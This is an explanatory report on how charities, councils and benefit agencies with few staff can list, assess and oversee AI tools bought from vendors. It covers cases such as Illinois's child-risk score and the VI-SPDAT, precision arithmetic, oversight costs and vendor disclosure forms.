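# Overseeing vendor AI in under-resourced social service organizations

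## Why charities and public agencies rely on AI they cannot inspect

Charities, local councils and benefit agencies increasingly use software that drafts case records, answers clients' questions, applies program rules or predicts harm. Outside suppliers make most of it. Vendor AI is an AI or automated decision system that such a supplier builds and controls. The buyer is the charity or public agency that acquires and uses it, even if it pays nothing, because many tools are free, donated or added as new features to software the office already has.

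A charity or agency that buys an AI tool can see its output but rarely its training data or the model (the trained program that turns an input into an output), and it seldom employs anyone who could judge them. Most buyers cannot build their own tool instead. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with staff in seven US cities. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, and only two, both large, were experimenting with making their own.

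### Four kinds of tool

An AI note-taker records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a summary or assessment for the case record. Worcestershire County Council in England wants its social workers to use one called Beam Notes, which turns meetings into structured reports, according to Eichler (2026) in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*. If a social worker visits an older man who lives alone, the draft from that visit goes into his file, where the manager who approves his care and the next worker on the case will probably rely on it. In *Fault Lines*, an interview study of UK public services, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) relay an interviewee's account of a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarize an assessment. The summary described something completely different, and the interviewee said the client might not have received the right care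 plan if the worker hadn't read it.

A chatbot answers questions that people type or speak. A housing charity might put one on its website to tell tenants how to apply for help with rent. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline may never apply, and because no case was opened, no file will show why. Some chatbots serve staff instead. *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI* (Perron, Goldkind and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that retrieves passages from an agency's official policies and then composes an answer from them, so that a worker can trace each answer to its source.

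An eligibility system applies program rules to a person's data to grant, deny or end benefits. US states use such systems for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to compare a household's size and income with the program's limits. Many of these systems contain no machine learning, but this section includes them because a mistake in a coded rule affects every case the rule applies to, and the agency may have no more insight into the vendor's code than into a neural network.

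A risk score is a number that predicts how likely an outcome such as harm or fraud is in a given case. In child protection, a hotline worker might see a score computed from past records while deciding whether to send an investigator. The decision is formally the worker's, but the score can affect a family's place in the queue.

Perron and colleagues place AI uses on a continuum of risk, with risk prediction and treatment planning near the top and administrative work such as sorting documents lower down. They would rule out some uses, including automated benefits decisions without meaningful human oversight. Benefit agencies already use software to determine eligibility, so the open question for them is how much oversight that software gets.

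### Who controls what

The vendor chooses both the data a tool learns from and the outcome it predicts. Nobody can observe "serious harm to a child" directly in a database, so a vendor trains its score on something the records do contain, such as whether a court later removed the child from home. The score then estimates the chance of removal, which also depends on how agencies and courts have behaved in the past, so a worker who reads it as the chance of harm is misreading it. The vendor also decides when to update the tool, and an update can change how it treats identical cases.

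The organization that buys an AI tool decides whether to use it, whom to use it on, and what staff do with its output. The buyer is also responsible for the result. A client who wrongly loses a benefit appeals against the agency, and the agency generally keeps its legal duties when it hires a vendor.

Vendors tend to insist on this split. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, a privacy specialist asked a vendor to help check whether employees were entering sensitive information into its tool. The vendor pointed to the contract's indemnification language and replied that such reviews were the city's job. When another city wanted to know whether a gunshot detection service still worked well, the vendor provided no evaluation or advice on how to do one, so the city had to create its own measures. Several interviewees had asked vendors for accuracy figures by demographic group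 or for the sources of the training data, but the vendors either claimed trade secrecy or didn't answer. One interviewee explained that cities had little leverage because the vendor could easily sell the same product to another city.

One exception was a vendor of software that counts visitors to city buildings. It dropped live video and retrained its model on other data after the city objected to watching people. The request was narrow and technically feasible, and the city had a privacy specialist who knew to make it.

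A company that sells a note-taker or a chatbot commonly rents a large language model from a supplier such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It sends the model the client's words with some instructions, then formats the output. Client data may therefore reach a company that has no contract with the buyer. The supplier can also replace or retire the model, which may change the summaries even if the vendor has not changed its own product. Some apparent vendor secrecy is probably ignorance, because the vendor did not train the model and does not know what went into it.

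An organization can do without both companies by running a small, freely available model on its own computers. Perron's research group runs one on a secure local server, where it sorts 50,000 case notes in 48 hours. A person spending two minutes on each note would need nearly 1,700 hours. The group also controls updates and keeps the notes in-house. But most social service organizations lack the skills to install, test and maintain such a model.

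### What "under-resourced" means in practice

The study of US cities offers the closest look at how staff shortages affect purchasing. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 18 employees from seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology departments. They recruited partly through their own contacts, including people who had already shown an interest in AI governance, so these cities were probably better prepared than most. Even so, only three had changed their purchasing practices for AI, while the other four assessed it like any other software.

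In a conventional public purchase, a city can ask questions as it plans, requests proposals, scores bids and negotiates a contract, all before anyone uses the product. Cities acquire much of their AI without these steps. Local law lets employees buy cheap items at their own discretion, and many AI subscriptions cost less than the limit. "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards," one city's chief data officer told the researchers. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have already negotiated, often without changing a word. Sometimes nobody knows that a purchase involves AI. One city hired a firm to grade its streets as a guide to construction spending and discovered that the firm's proprietary model was assigning the grades.

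Cities that did have privacy staff usually had two to five people to review every technology purchase. Several cities had added AI reviews to this work without adding staff. Reviewers could warn colleagues about a product but often lacked the authority to stop the purchase. None of the cities used the ready-made resources of the Government AI Coalition, a network of several hundred US governments, without changing them. One city found the coalition's list of questions for vendors too long and kept ten.

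British councils look no stronger. One of the 17 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 cited a government review in which staff with a digital or data background made up 2% of the local public sector's headcount, compared with 6% across the whole public sector. Councils also face a concentrated market. The researchers put Microsoft's contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, nearly three times the next supplier's total, and one interviewee said councils were, to an extent, "at the mercy of vendors". When councils discussed whether a tool was working, they seldom mentioned error rates, complaints or near misses.

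Charities have even less, and the figures on them should be read with more caution. The Charity Digital Skills Report, an annual UK survey, drew 807 responses in 2026, 71% of them from charities with incomes of up to £1 million. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026) reports that 79% of organizations routinely use AI, while 44% take no action to manage its risks. A third of boards have poor AI skills, and 46% of charities have no trustee with digital skills. The share reporting a lack of trust in AI tools rose from 15% to 35% in a year, so the growth in use does not reflect growing confidence. While the survey was still open, Amar, one of its co-founders, wrote in *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down* (2026) that 55% of charities named limited skills and technical expertise as their biggest barrier to adopting AI.

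Civil Society reports that 36% of small charities have an AI policy. That may be too high, because the figure of just over a third in Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress* includes small charities that are still developing a policy. The comparable figure for large charities is almost four in five. A written policy is also weak evidence of oversight, because a charity can adopt one without ever examining a tool.

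The survey may also overstate how many charities use AI, because charities that use more digital technology are likely to be the ones answering a questionnaire on digital skills. Charity Excellence's *AI Future Charity Report Part 1 April 2026* (2026) compares the survey's 2025 edition, in which 76% of charities used AI, with research from the same year by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. Only 3% of trustees told the Commission that their charity used AI. Different samples must explain part of the gap. Trustees may also not know what their staff are doing, since most of the use in the 2025 survey was informal, by individuals working on their own, and only 2% of charities used AI at a strategic level.

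Care providers, many of them small businesses or charities, report a different shortage, that of clear guidance on AI. In October 2026 Care England, which represents providers, published research with the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and two other partners. Most of the 26 care leaders who answered its survey used AI daily and felt at least somewhat confident with it, though few had much formal training. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reported that their greatest difficulty was uncertainty about what AI governance requires of them. Many had written their own policies because they had nothing clearer to follow, and they did not feel that regulators or the public bodies that commission care were helping. They also had to check what the AI wrote for accuracy, bias and completeness, which added to their work. The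 survey is too small to represent the whole sector, but Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders’ experiences of using AI published* notes that a fuller report, with 20 interviews, is due later in the year. The Department for Education has since issued non-statutory guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), for children's and adults' services in England.

### Why the buying continues

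Organizations keep acquiring AI tools they cannot check because the shortage of money and staff that prevents checking also makes the tools attractive. Worcestershire faces a £98 million budget gap next year. It is consulting on cutting the equivalent of 22 full-time posts in children's and adult social care, with AI taking over administrative work. Eichler reports that the note-taker could free 20% to 30% of social workers' time. The council's deputy leader described the plan as transforming services rather than removing staff. The union Unison replied that the posts are critical to safeguarding. If the council cuts the posts before anyone measures the time saved, it will have fewer people to check the drafts and a strong reason not to find fault with them.

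In the United States a federal law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, adds a financial push. It changes the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the food aid that more than 37 million people received in March 2026. Washington has always paid the full cost of the benefits. From October 2027 a state's share will depend on its payment error rate, the percentage of benefit money paid above or below what households should have received. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) sets out the scale:

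| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| Over 10% | 15% |

Nine states had rates below 6% in the 2025 fiscal year. Missouri, at 8.7%, would owe 10% of roughly $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year. At 7.9%, it would owe half that. States with rates of at least 13.34% get extra time. Since October 2026, states have also had to pay 75% of the program's administrative costs, up from half.

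So a product that promises fewer payment errors can seem worth almost any price. But it is hard to tell from a state's payment error rate whether the product works. States estimate their rates from samples of cases, and *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that random chance alone will make states' costs swing considerably from year to year. A vendor could take credit for a lucky sample. The rate also leaves out eligible families whom the state wrongly turns away, because they receive no payment, so a state could improve its figure with stricter checks that shut out people who qualify. State lawmakers introduced roughly 100 bills in 35 states in 2026 in response to the SNAP changes, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026) argues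 that many would make it harder for eligible families to get help, often without evidence that they would reduce errors. The Center opposes the law, but its point about missing evidence holds regardless.

Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, reported that the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a farm bill on December 6, 2026, that would postpone the cost sharing until fiscal year 2030. Congress has not passed the bill, so the cost sharing is still due to begin in October 2027. Dozens of Republican lawmakers oppose the delay, according to The Highland County Press' *New version of farm bill delays Republicans' SNAP changes by two years*. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, also argues against it, on the grounds that high-error states should not keep billing federal taxpayers for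 improper benefits.

The same law requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work or take part in a comparable activity, unless they are exempt. States must therefore collect and check information that their eligibility systems never handled before, and they have turned to the companies that already run those systems. In March, *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) documented the resulting contracts. In October, *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) reported that Democratic senators had spent a year investigating these vendors, which receive billions of public dollars, and now wanted stricter federal rules for them.

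The Medicaid work requirement was due to start on January 1, 2027, but in November the federal government offered states an optional six-month grace period. States that take it can test and improve their systems through June 30, 2027, without denying or ending coverage for otherwise eligible people who fail to comply (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). At the end of November, millions of people still didn't know when the rules would apply to them (Associated Press, 2026, *Medicaid work requirements leave millions uncertain as states prepare for 2027 changes*).

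### How to read an error figure

Even when a vendor answers every question, the buyer may not be able to interpret the answers. A privacy manager in one of the US cities described asking vendors for a standard statistical measure of fit and having no idea whether the number they gave was good. For tools that flag cases, knowing a few terms and doing some arithmetic can help buyers interpret much of what vendors tell them.

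Suppose 20 of 1,000 families face serious harm. The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is before anyone uses a tool, is 2%. A risk score catches 80% of those families and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Facing serious harm | Not facing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 98 families are false alarms, meaning the tool flags them but the outcome is absent. The four in the row below are missed cases, where the outcome is present but the tool does not flag it. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 114, or 14%. An investigator who follows up every flag will find no serious harm in about six visits out of seven.

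People easily confuse two of these numbers. "Wrongly flags 10%" describes the families who are not at risk. Among the families the tool flags, 86% are false alarms. The gap comes from the base rate, since 10% of a very large group outnumbers 80% of a very small one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases the tool catches and *f* the share of other cases it wrongly flags, then

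precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

At a base rate of 20%, the same tool would correctly flag 160 families and wrongly flag 80, and its precision would rise to 67%. A vendor can therefore quote an accurate precision figure from an agency where harm is common, but precision will be much lower for a buyer whose clients are mostly safe.

Overall accuracy is even less useful. The tool in the example classifies 898 of 1,000 families correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 980 correctly.

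The same terms apply to an eligibility system meant to find people who no longer qualify, where a false alarm is an eligible person whose benefits the agency may stop. The terms work less well for note-takers and chatbots, because those tools produce text, and a reviewer has to count omissions and made-up statements.

Most risk scores also have a threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering it catches more of the families at risk but also raises more false alarms. The agency and the public it serves should decide how many needless investigations are worth one child found in time, but an agency that accepts the vendor's default threshold leaves that decision to the vendor.

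## Listing the AI in use and deciding what to buy

Oversight starts with a list of the AI tools in use, because nobody can test a tool or question its vendor without knowing that the organization uses it. The list also helps managers decide what to buy. For example, a manager who sees that two listed tools already draft letters may decide that the office doesn't need a third tool for that.

### How tools arrive without review

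AI can enter an organization through cheap subscriptions on office credit cards, which Johnson and colleagues found in US cities. Technology companies also give charities free or heavily discounted licences. A donated licence produces no invoice, so the finance officer has no reason to ask what it does.

Suppliers also add AI to products an organization already has. For example, a case management system gains a button that summarizes the file, or a video-call service starts producing meeting minutes. The supplier of Tessa, a US eating disorders charity's chatbot, added generative AI to it.

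Staff also bring in their own tools. A caseworker who is behind on her notes can paste them into a free chatbot from a personal account. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarizes discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a UK charity, held with technology suppliers, sector bodies and, at one meeting, 54 people from councils and adult social care. Participants agreed that staff were already using AI informally alongside the official tools, and some warned that a ban could drive unmanaged use. The discussions were not formal research, but they suggest that a manager will learn more by asking staff what they use, and promising that nobody will get into trouble for answering, than by issuing a ban.

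The way to find an AI tool depends on how it came into the organization. Card statements and expense claims show the cheap subscriptions, and whoever administers the office software can check which AI features are active. An organization's account with a technology donation scheme should list its free licences. Only staff can report the AI tools they use through personal accounts.

### A one-page inventory

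A manager without technical training can fill in the inventory below because its questions are about what a tool does in the office, not how it works. The example entry is for an invented housing charity with a new chatbot on its website.

| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What is the tool, and who supplies it? | Chat assistant on our website, from the company that hosts the site |
| How did it get here? | Came with an update in March, no new contract |
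| Who uses it, and about whom? | Tenants asking about help with rent, about 200 a month |
| What information goes in? | Whatever tenants type, sometimes names and debts |
| What comes out, and what happens next? | An answer that the tenant acts on. No staff member sees it |
| What is the worst likely mistake? | A wrong deadline, so the tenant never applies |
| Who would notice, and could we put it right in time? | Probably nobody, and no |
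| Who here is responsible for it? | Advice manager |
| How do we switch it off, and when does it renew? | Website settings. Renews on April 1 |

"Don't know" is an acceptable answer at first. It tells the manager what to ask the vendor.

Old rule-based systems belong on the list even if nobody in the office would call them AI. Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, worked largely from fixed rules. Such systems get harder to oversee as they age, because the staff who helped write the rules leave and the law changes while the code stays the same. Restricting the list to "AI" also invites arguments about what counts, and a busy manager may settle them by leaving a disputed tool off. It is easier to ask whether software, or a form that adds up points, affects what happens to a client.

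### Which tools to examine first

An office with one part-time reviewer cannot examine twenty tools properly. It can rank them using just two answers from the inventory: what each tool's output decides, and whether staff could undo an error before it hurts someone.

| What the output does | Staff could undo an error in time | Staff could not |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the office and affects no client | List it and move on | Check backups and data protection |
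| Informs a record or a decision that a person makes | Check a sample of its output every month | Examine it fully within three months |
| Decides, or reaches the client directly | Examine it fully within three months | Switch it off until someone has examined it |

"In time" matters because the harm from many errors remains after they are corrected. A benefits agency can repay money that it wrongly withheld, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. An eligibility system that an agency cannot switch off should be examined first, and staff should check its denials until the examination is done. Any tool that sends client data to an outside company also needs a data protection check, whatever its position in the table.

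The correct row for a tool depends on how staff use its output, which may differ from the product's description. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, now attaches an AI summary to referrals that arrive through its online portal. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, draws on the government's published record of the tool, which states that caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month. Illingworth worries that a summary may leave out a page that matters, so that the case stops at this first look and nothing in the summary shows why it should have gone further. This error is hypothetical, but the possibility is enough to put the tool in the middle row and the right-hand column.

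### Starting from the problem

A tool is easiest to turn down before anyone has seen a demonstration, so the buyer should first state the problem in a sentence that does not mention AI, such as "assessments reach the file nine days after the visit". The buyer should then set a target with a number and a date, such as three days by June with no more corrections than now. Several of the people Lacey heard from contrasted this approach with buying a tool because another organization uses it or because it looks innovative. They also advised trying the software a council already owns before buying more. Some suppliers said they discourage long, loosely defined pilots. Suppliers have their own reasons to want a quick decision, but a pilot without a target can't fail, so the buyer has no reason to stop it.

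The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI-Ready* (2024), an evaluation guide for US health and human services agencies, grades proposals green, yellow or red. A proposal gets green on the choice of technology only if it makes a compelling case that AI will outperform other approaches. It gets yellow if, for example, nobody has measured how well a simpler solution works. The guide also recommends setting in advance when the agency will decide whether to continue. Amsterdam, for instance, dropped a model for screening welfare applications after a pilot.

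Such guides are most useful once someone has made a proposal. The Situate AI Guidebook is for the earlier stage, when an AI project is only an idea. Anna Kawakami and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published it in 2024, after designing it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates in the United States. It consists mainly of questions for such people to discuss together about what the tool is for, what its social and legal effects might be, whether the data can support it, and whether the agency can govern it. A hotline worker might explain in that meeting that callers' reports are often too vague to score, which a purchasing officer probably wouldn't know. The design process did not test whether agencies that discuss these questions make better decisions. Buyers will also have to ask a vendor many of the data questions. A small charity could borrow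 the format by discussing the idea for an hour with a caseworker, a trustee and a former client.

### A child protection score that Illinois dropped

Once the buyer has named an outcome, it can ask whether the tool predicts that outcome or a stand-in for it. This was unclear for Rapid Safety Feedback, a risk score used by the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services. Eckerd Connects, a Florida nonprofit, and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology gave each child reported to the state's abuse hotline a score from 1 to 100. The department said publicly that the score rated a child's risk of death or severe injury in the next two years, but after the program ended, Eckerd Connects said the score measured how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or serious harm.

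A child may closely resemble past victims and still be very unlikely to die, because many children who come to no serious harm resemble them too. The agency's data listed more than 4,100 children as having a 90% or higher probability of death or severe injury within two years. If that had been their real risk, about 3,700 of them would have died or been severely injured in that time. The data listed 369 children, all under nine, at 100%.

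The agency bought the program without competitive bidding, a stage at which someone might have asked what the score meant. Its director, George Sheldon, had worked closely with Eckerd when he headed Florida's child welfare department. The program cost $366,000, according to the Associated Press (2017), though an earlier Chicago Tribune story quoted by Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, put the contract at $375,000. The state inspector general found that the agency had committed mismanagement by processing no-bid contracts as grants, according to Edgar County Watchdogs (2017), a local watchdog site. As a result, the inspectors could not tell whether a local company would have done the same work for less.

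The most detailed account, Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017), is openly hostile to Sheldon but relies heavily on the Tribune's reporting. Eckerd said in its contract papers that it had virtually eliminated abuse-related deaths among the children in its care in one Florida county. The Tribune found that at least five children had died under Eckerd's supervision there in 2015 and 2016. Eckerd replied that four of the deaths were accidental or natural, and that the fifth child, an alleged homicide victim, had never received a Rapid Safety Feedback assessment.

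In Illinois, a 17-month-old girl died in April 2017 after at least ten abuse investigations. She had not received a high risk score. A 22-month-old boy died a month later after eight investigations into his home. A rule that sent a supervisor to every home with a child under three and at least five investigations would have flagged both homes. That rule comes from hindsight, and nobody knows how many other homes it would have flagged, but the agency could have counted those homes before it paid for a score.

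Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the program in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) attributes the failure to both sides. The agency's data had entry errors and gaps, and regulations forced it to erase abuse reports it had judged unfounded. The Associated Press adds that the program did not link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or other adults in the home. The alerts went to front-line caseworkers with no training in the system, although Eckerd said only supervisors it had trained should see the scores.

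Eckerd Connects defended its model, pointing out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analyzed. That is fairly selective, and two deaths do not prove that the score was useless. To judge it, the agency would have needed to know how many of the flagged children later came to serious harm, and the coverage doesn't give that figure. Walker did keep the case-review training that Eckerd provided. Fifteen staff and three supervisors were using it to review about 2,700 families already receiving services and identify those at highest risk.

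### The VI-SPDAT questionnaire

Homelessness charities had a similar experience with a tool that contains no machine learning. The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) is a questionnaire about health, drug use, time spent homeless and daily functioning. The interviewer adds up the points. For single adults, the recommendation is no housing help for a score of 0 to 3, rapid re-housing (a short-term subsidy) for 4 to 7, and permanent supportive housing for 8 or more. The consulting firm OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions launched the tool in 2013. By 2019, communities in more than 40 US states were using it (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019, *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*).

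The score was supposed to measure vulnerability, but communities used it to decide what kind of housing a person should get. Wilkey and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found no sign that the score was related to a person's ability to keep a particular kind of housing. The few peer-reviewed studies also raised doubts about whether the same person would get the same score on another day or from another interviewer. Scores correlated only very weakly with established scales for trauma, addiction and psychiatric symptoms. Studies conflict on whether scores predict who will return to homelessness. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) cites one study of the youth version that found they did and another, of single adults, that found the opposite.

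Part of the trouble is that people must report their own problems to a stranger. An assessor in Minnesota told researchers that some questions seemed incriminating, so clients did not answer honestly. Another recalled that clients used to be advised to have no problems if they wanted a place. Following that advice would lower a client's VI-SPDAT score.

Wilkey and colleagues at the research group C4 Innovations also analyzed assessments from 2014 to 2018 in four areas of Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. People of color scored lower on average than white people. Among single adults, but not families, white people were more likely to score high enough for permanent supportive housing. Race predicted the answers on 11 of the 16 subscales, and most subscales favored problems that white clients were more likely to report. One of the four areas used a modified questionnaire, and the researchers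 reported its results separately. They had no independent measure of need, so the lower scores alone do not prove that the questionnaire underrated anyone's need. But the National Alliance to End Homelessness counts at least three studies that found racial disparities. A tool that rations scarce housing should have to pass a test for such disparities before anyone uses it.

Hennepin County's *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used* (2020) announced that local leaders in Minnesota had voted to stop using the questionnaire, partly because of the C4 study. OrgCode itself called for a replacement in December 2020. When it explained the decision in January 2021, OrgCode agreed that it had not designed the tool with racial or gender equity in mind. It also argued that communities had misused a quick triage questionnaire by treating it as a full assessment and its score as the decision. Anyone could download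 the VI-SPDAT for free and without training, which OrgCode called "potentially a mistake".

Withdrawal was slow because the questionnaire was part of so many local databases and procedures. OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* warned that services might halt if everyone stopped using it at once, and expected the transition to take a year or two. Before adopting a free tool, a charity should therefore work out what it would use if the tool were withdrawn.

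### When a language model reads case notes

A tool that reads text can also measure a stand-in for what it is meant to measure. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. Caseworkers there agree on a service plan with each family, which includes activities such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could detect a family's progress on its plan from the case notes.

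The study used Llama 3.1, a small model run on local computers. Researchers randomly chose 100 cases from the records of 720 families, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. For each of 6,031 notes, the model first wrote a summary and then answered yes or no to whether the note showed work on a planned activity. A researcher labeled the same notes by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about the ambiguous ones.

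| Length of case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

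kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the shortest cases chance would produce agreement of about 50%, and the model's 80% is 60% of the way from there to perfect.

The model did worst on the longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. Some errors had technical causes. The model missed hospital acronyms and a reference to a mental health form, and because the researchers had removed names, it attributed another person's actions to one parent. Other errors came from the task itself. In long cases, new troubles arise, such as a parent's house arrest, and the plan no longer describes what the family needs, so matching notes to the plan becomes a poor measure of progress. Staff also did not always agree on the right answer. When one plan called for a mediator between separated parents, the caseworker reluctantly did the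 mediating herself, and staff saw arguments for and against counting that as work on the plan.

The study covers one agency, one model and mostly one person's labels, and no caseworker used the tool on a live case. Current models are far stronger than Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and would probably handle the acronyms better, but they still could not measure progress against an outdated plan. An agency considering such a product could first read twenty of its own longest case files to check whether the plans still fit the families.

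### Comparing a simple rule or more staff

Vendors often compare their product with doing nothing. The buyer should also compare it with a rule that its own staff could write, and with spending the money on people. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state that planned to double-check some food-aid cases before paying them. Using past cases, the state projected that three simple rules for choosing which cases to check would cut its payment error rate by about 25%. Experienced caseworkers needed less than five minutes per case if they checked only income. Although the 25% is a projection, a buyer can use it as a benchmark for a vendor's product.

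The main part of the November 2026 paper is a simulation of three ways to target such reviews. It uses federal quality-control data, in which auditors have already recorded the errors in a sample of cases. In the first, a risk score ranks the cases and reviewers search the riskiest ones for errors. In the second, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the pay stub. In the third, which combines the two, reviewers check the flags in order of risk score and then search the cases without flags.

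States must start to share benefit costs when their error rates reach 6%. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above that rate, the combined approach brought 26 below it, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both of the first two methods brought the rate below 6%, risk scores alone typically required about seven times as much reviewer time as the combined approach.

Chohlas-Wood did not run a language model, however. The simulation assumes AI would flag 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, and that 80% of its flags would be right. It also assumes that reviewers would spend 5 minutes on each flag and fix 80% of the real errors, while an ordinary check of one part of a case would take 10 minutes and succeed 50% of the time. Much of the combined approach's advantage comes from these assumptions. If ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time, risk scores alone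 cost 2.8 times as much as the combined approach, rather than seven times as much.

The paper varies most of its assumptions but never the precision of the flags. If only 40% of flags were right, reviewers would need to check twice as many to find each real error. That is roughly the same as doubling the time per flag, which reduces the cost ratio to 4.2 in the simulation. Lower precision would also leave more errors in place, because the combined approach doesn't search a case further once it has a flag, even a false one.

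States also differ in the kind of errors they make. In California, AI flags alone reached the target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed. In Massachusetts, the flags never reached it because too many errors involved facts missing from the file, such as a job the applicant had not reported. A state can check this before talking to a vendor by sorting its past errors by whether they are visible in the file.

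The cost figures leave out building the system and connecting it to the state's software. They also assume the best-performing choice of what to check, which was picked with hindsight. The simulation does not measure delays or wrongful denials, so it cannot show whether eligible families would be better off. But in the simulation, review generally cost much less than even the smallest penalty a state would face, so a state that distrusts AI flags could hire more reviewers and probably still save money.

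### Counting the cost of oversight

Vendors of AI note-takers usually advertise the time saved on writing. Suppose a team produces 400 notes a month and the tool saves 30 minutes on each, or 200 hours in all. If a worker needs 10 minutes to check each draft, checking takes 67 hours and leaves 133. In general, with *n* notes a month, *s* minutes saved and *c* minutes of checking on each, and *F* hours of other oversight work, the monthly gain in hours is

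*n*(*s* − *c*) / 60 − *F*.

*F* includes training, comparing a sample of notes with the recordings, and managing the contract. If 20 workers each need three hours of training a year, that is 5 hours a month. Comparing 20 notes with their recordings at 45 minutes each takes 15 hours, and managing the contract takes a day a month, or 8 hours. The monthly gain falls from 133 hours to 105, or about five hours per worker. That is a real benefit, but it is spread in small amounts across 20 people's weeks, so the organization cannot cut a post and expect the work to get done. The result depends heavily on the checking time. If careful checking takes 20 minutes, the gain is 67 hours before other oversight and 39 after it.

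A small charity gains less from the tool, because some of the oversight work does not shrink with the number of notes. With 40 notes a month, the same tool saves 13 hours after checking. Each month, training four workers takes an hour, comparing five notes with their recordings takes nearly four, and the contract still takes a day. That leaves a saving of about half an hour a month, and the charity must also pay for the licence. Unless someone else can take on part of the oversight, the charity should probably not buy the tool.

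## Checking the vendor's claims before purchase

Even when a tool looks worth its cost, the buyer has only the vendor's word that it works. Many US governments begin by sending the vendor a disclosure form, a standard set of written questions about the product. One of the most widely used is the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet.

### The AI FactSheet

The coalition began in San José, California, where vendors were reluctant to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use. Staff in other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. They published the FactSheet the following March. The coalition now has more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026).

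The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* contains 23 open-ended questions for vendors. They cover the data behind the system, its current performance, the conditions under which it performs poorly, and whether users can keep the old version after an update. Vendors must also state whether anyone has studied the tool's accuracy and bias, and whether the agency may read the study. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organizations have used the form.

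*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers separately, using a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, and then settled their disagreements. The study also included interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

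| Score | What the vendor disclosed | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or nothing relevant | 22 vendors | 21 vendors |
| 2 | Some information, but few specifics or no test method | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | Specific information, including how the vendor tested | 7 | 0 |

Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 earned the top score. That score requires a vendor to name the specific tasks its tool performs and the uses that are unsuitable or untested.

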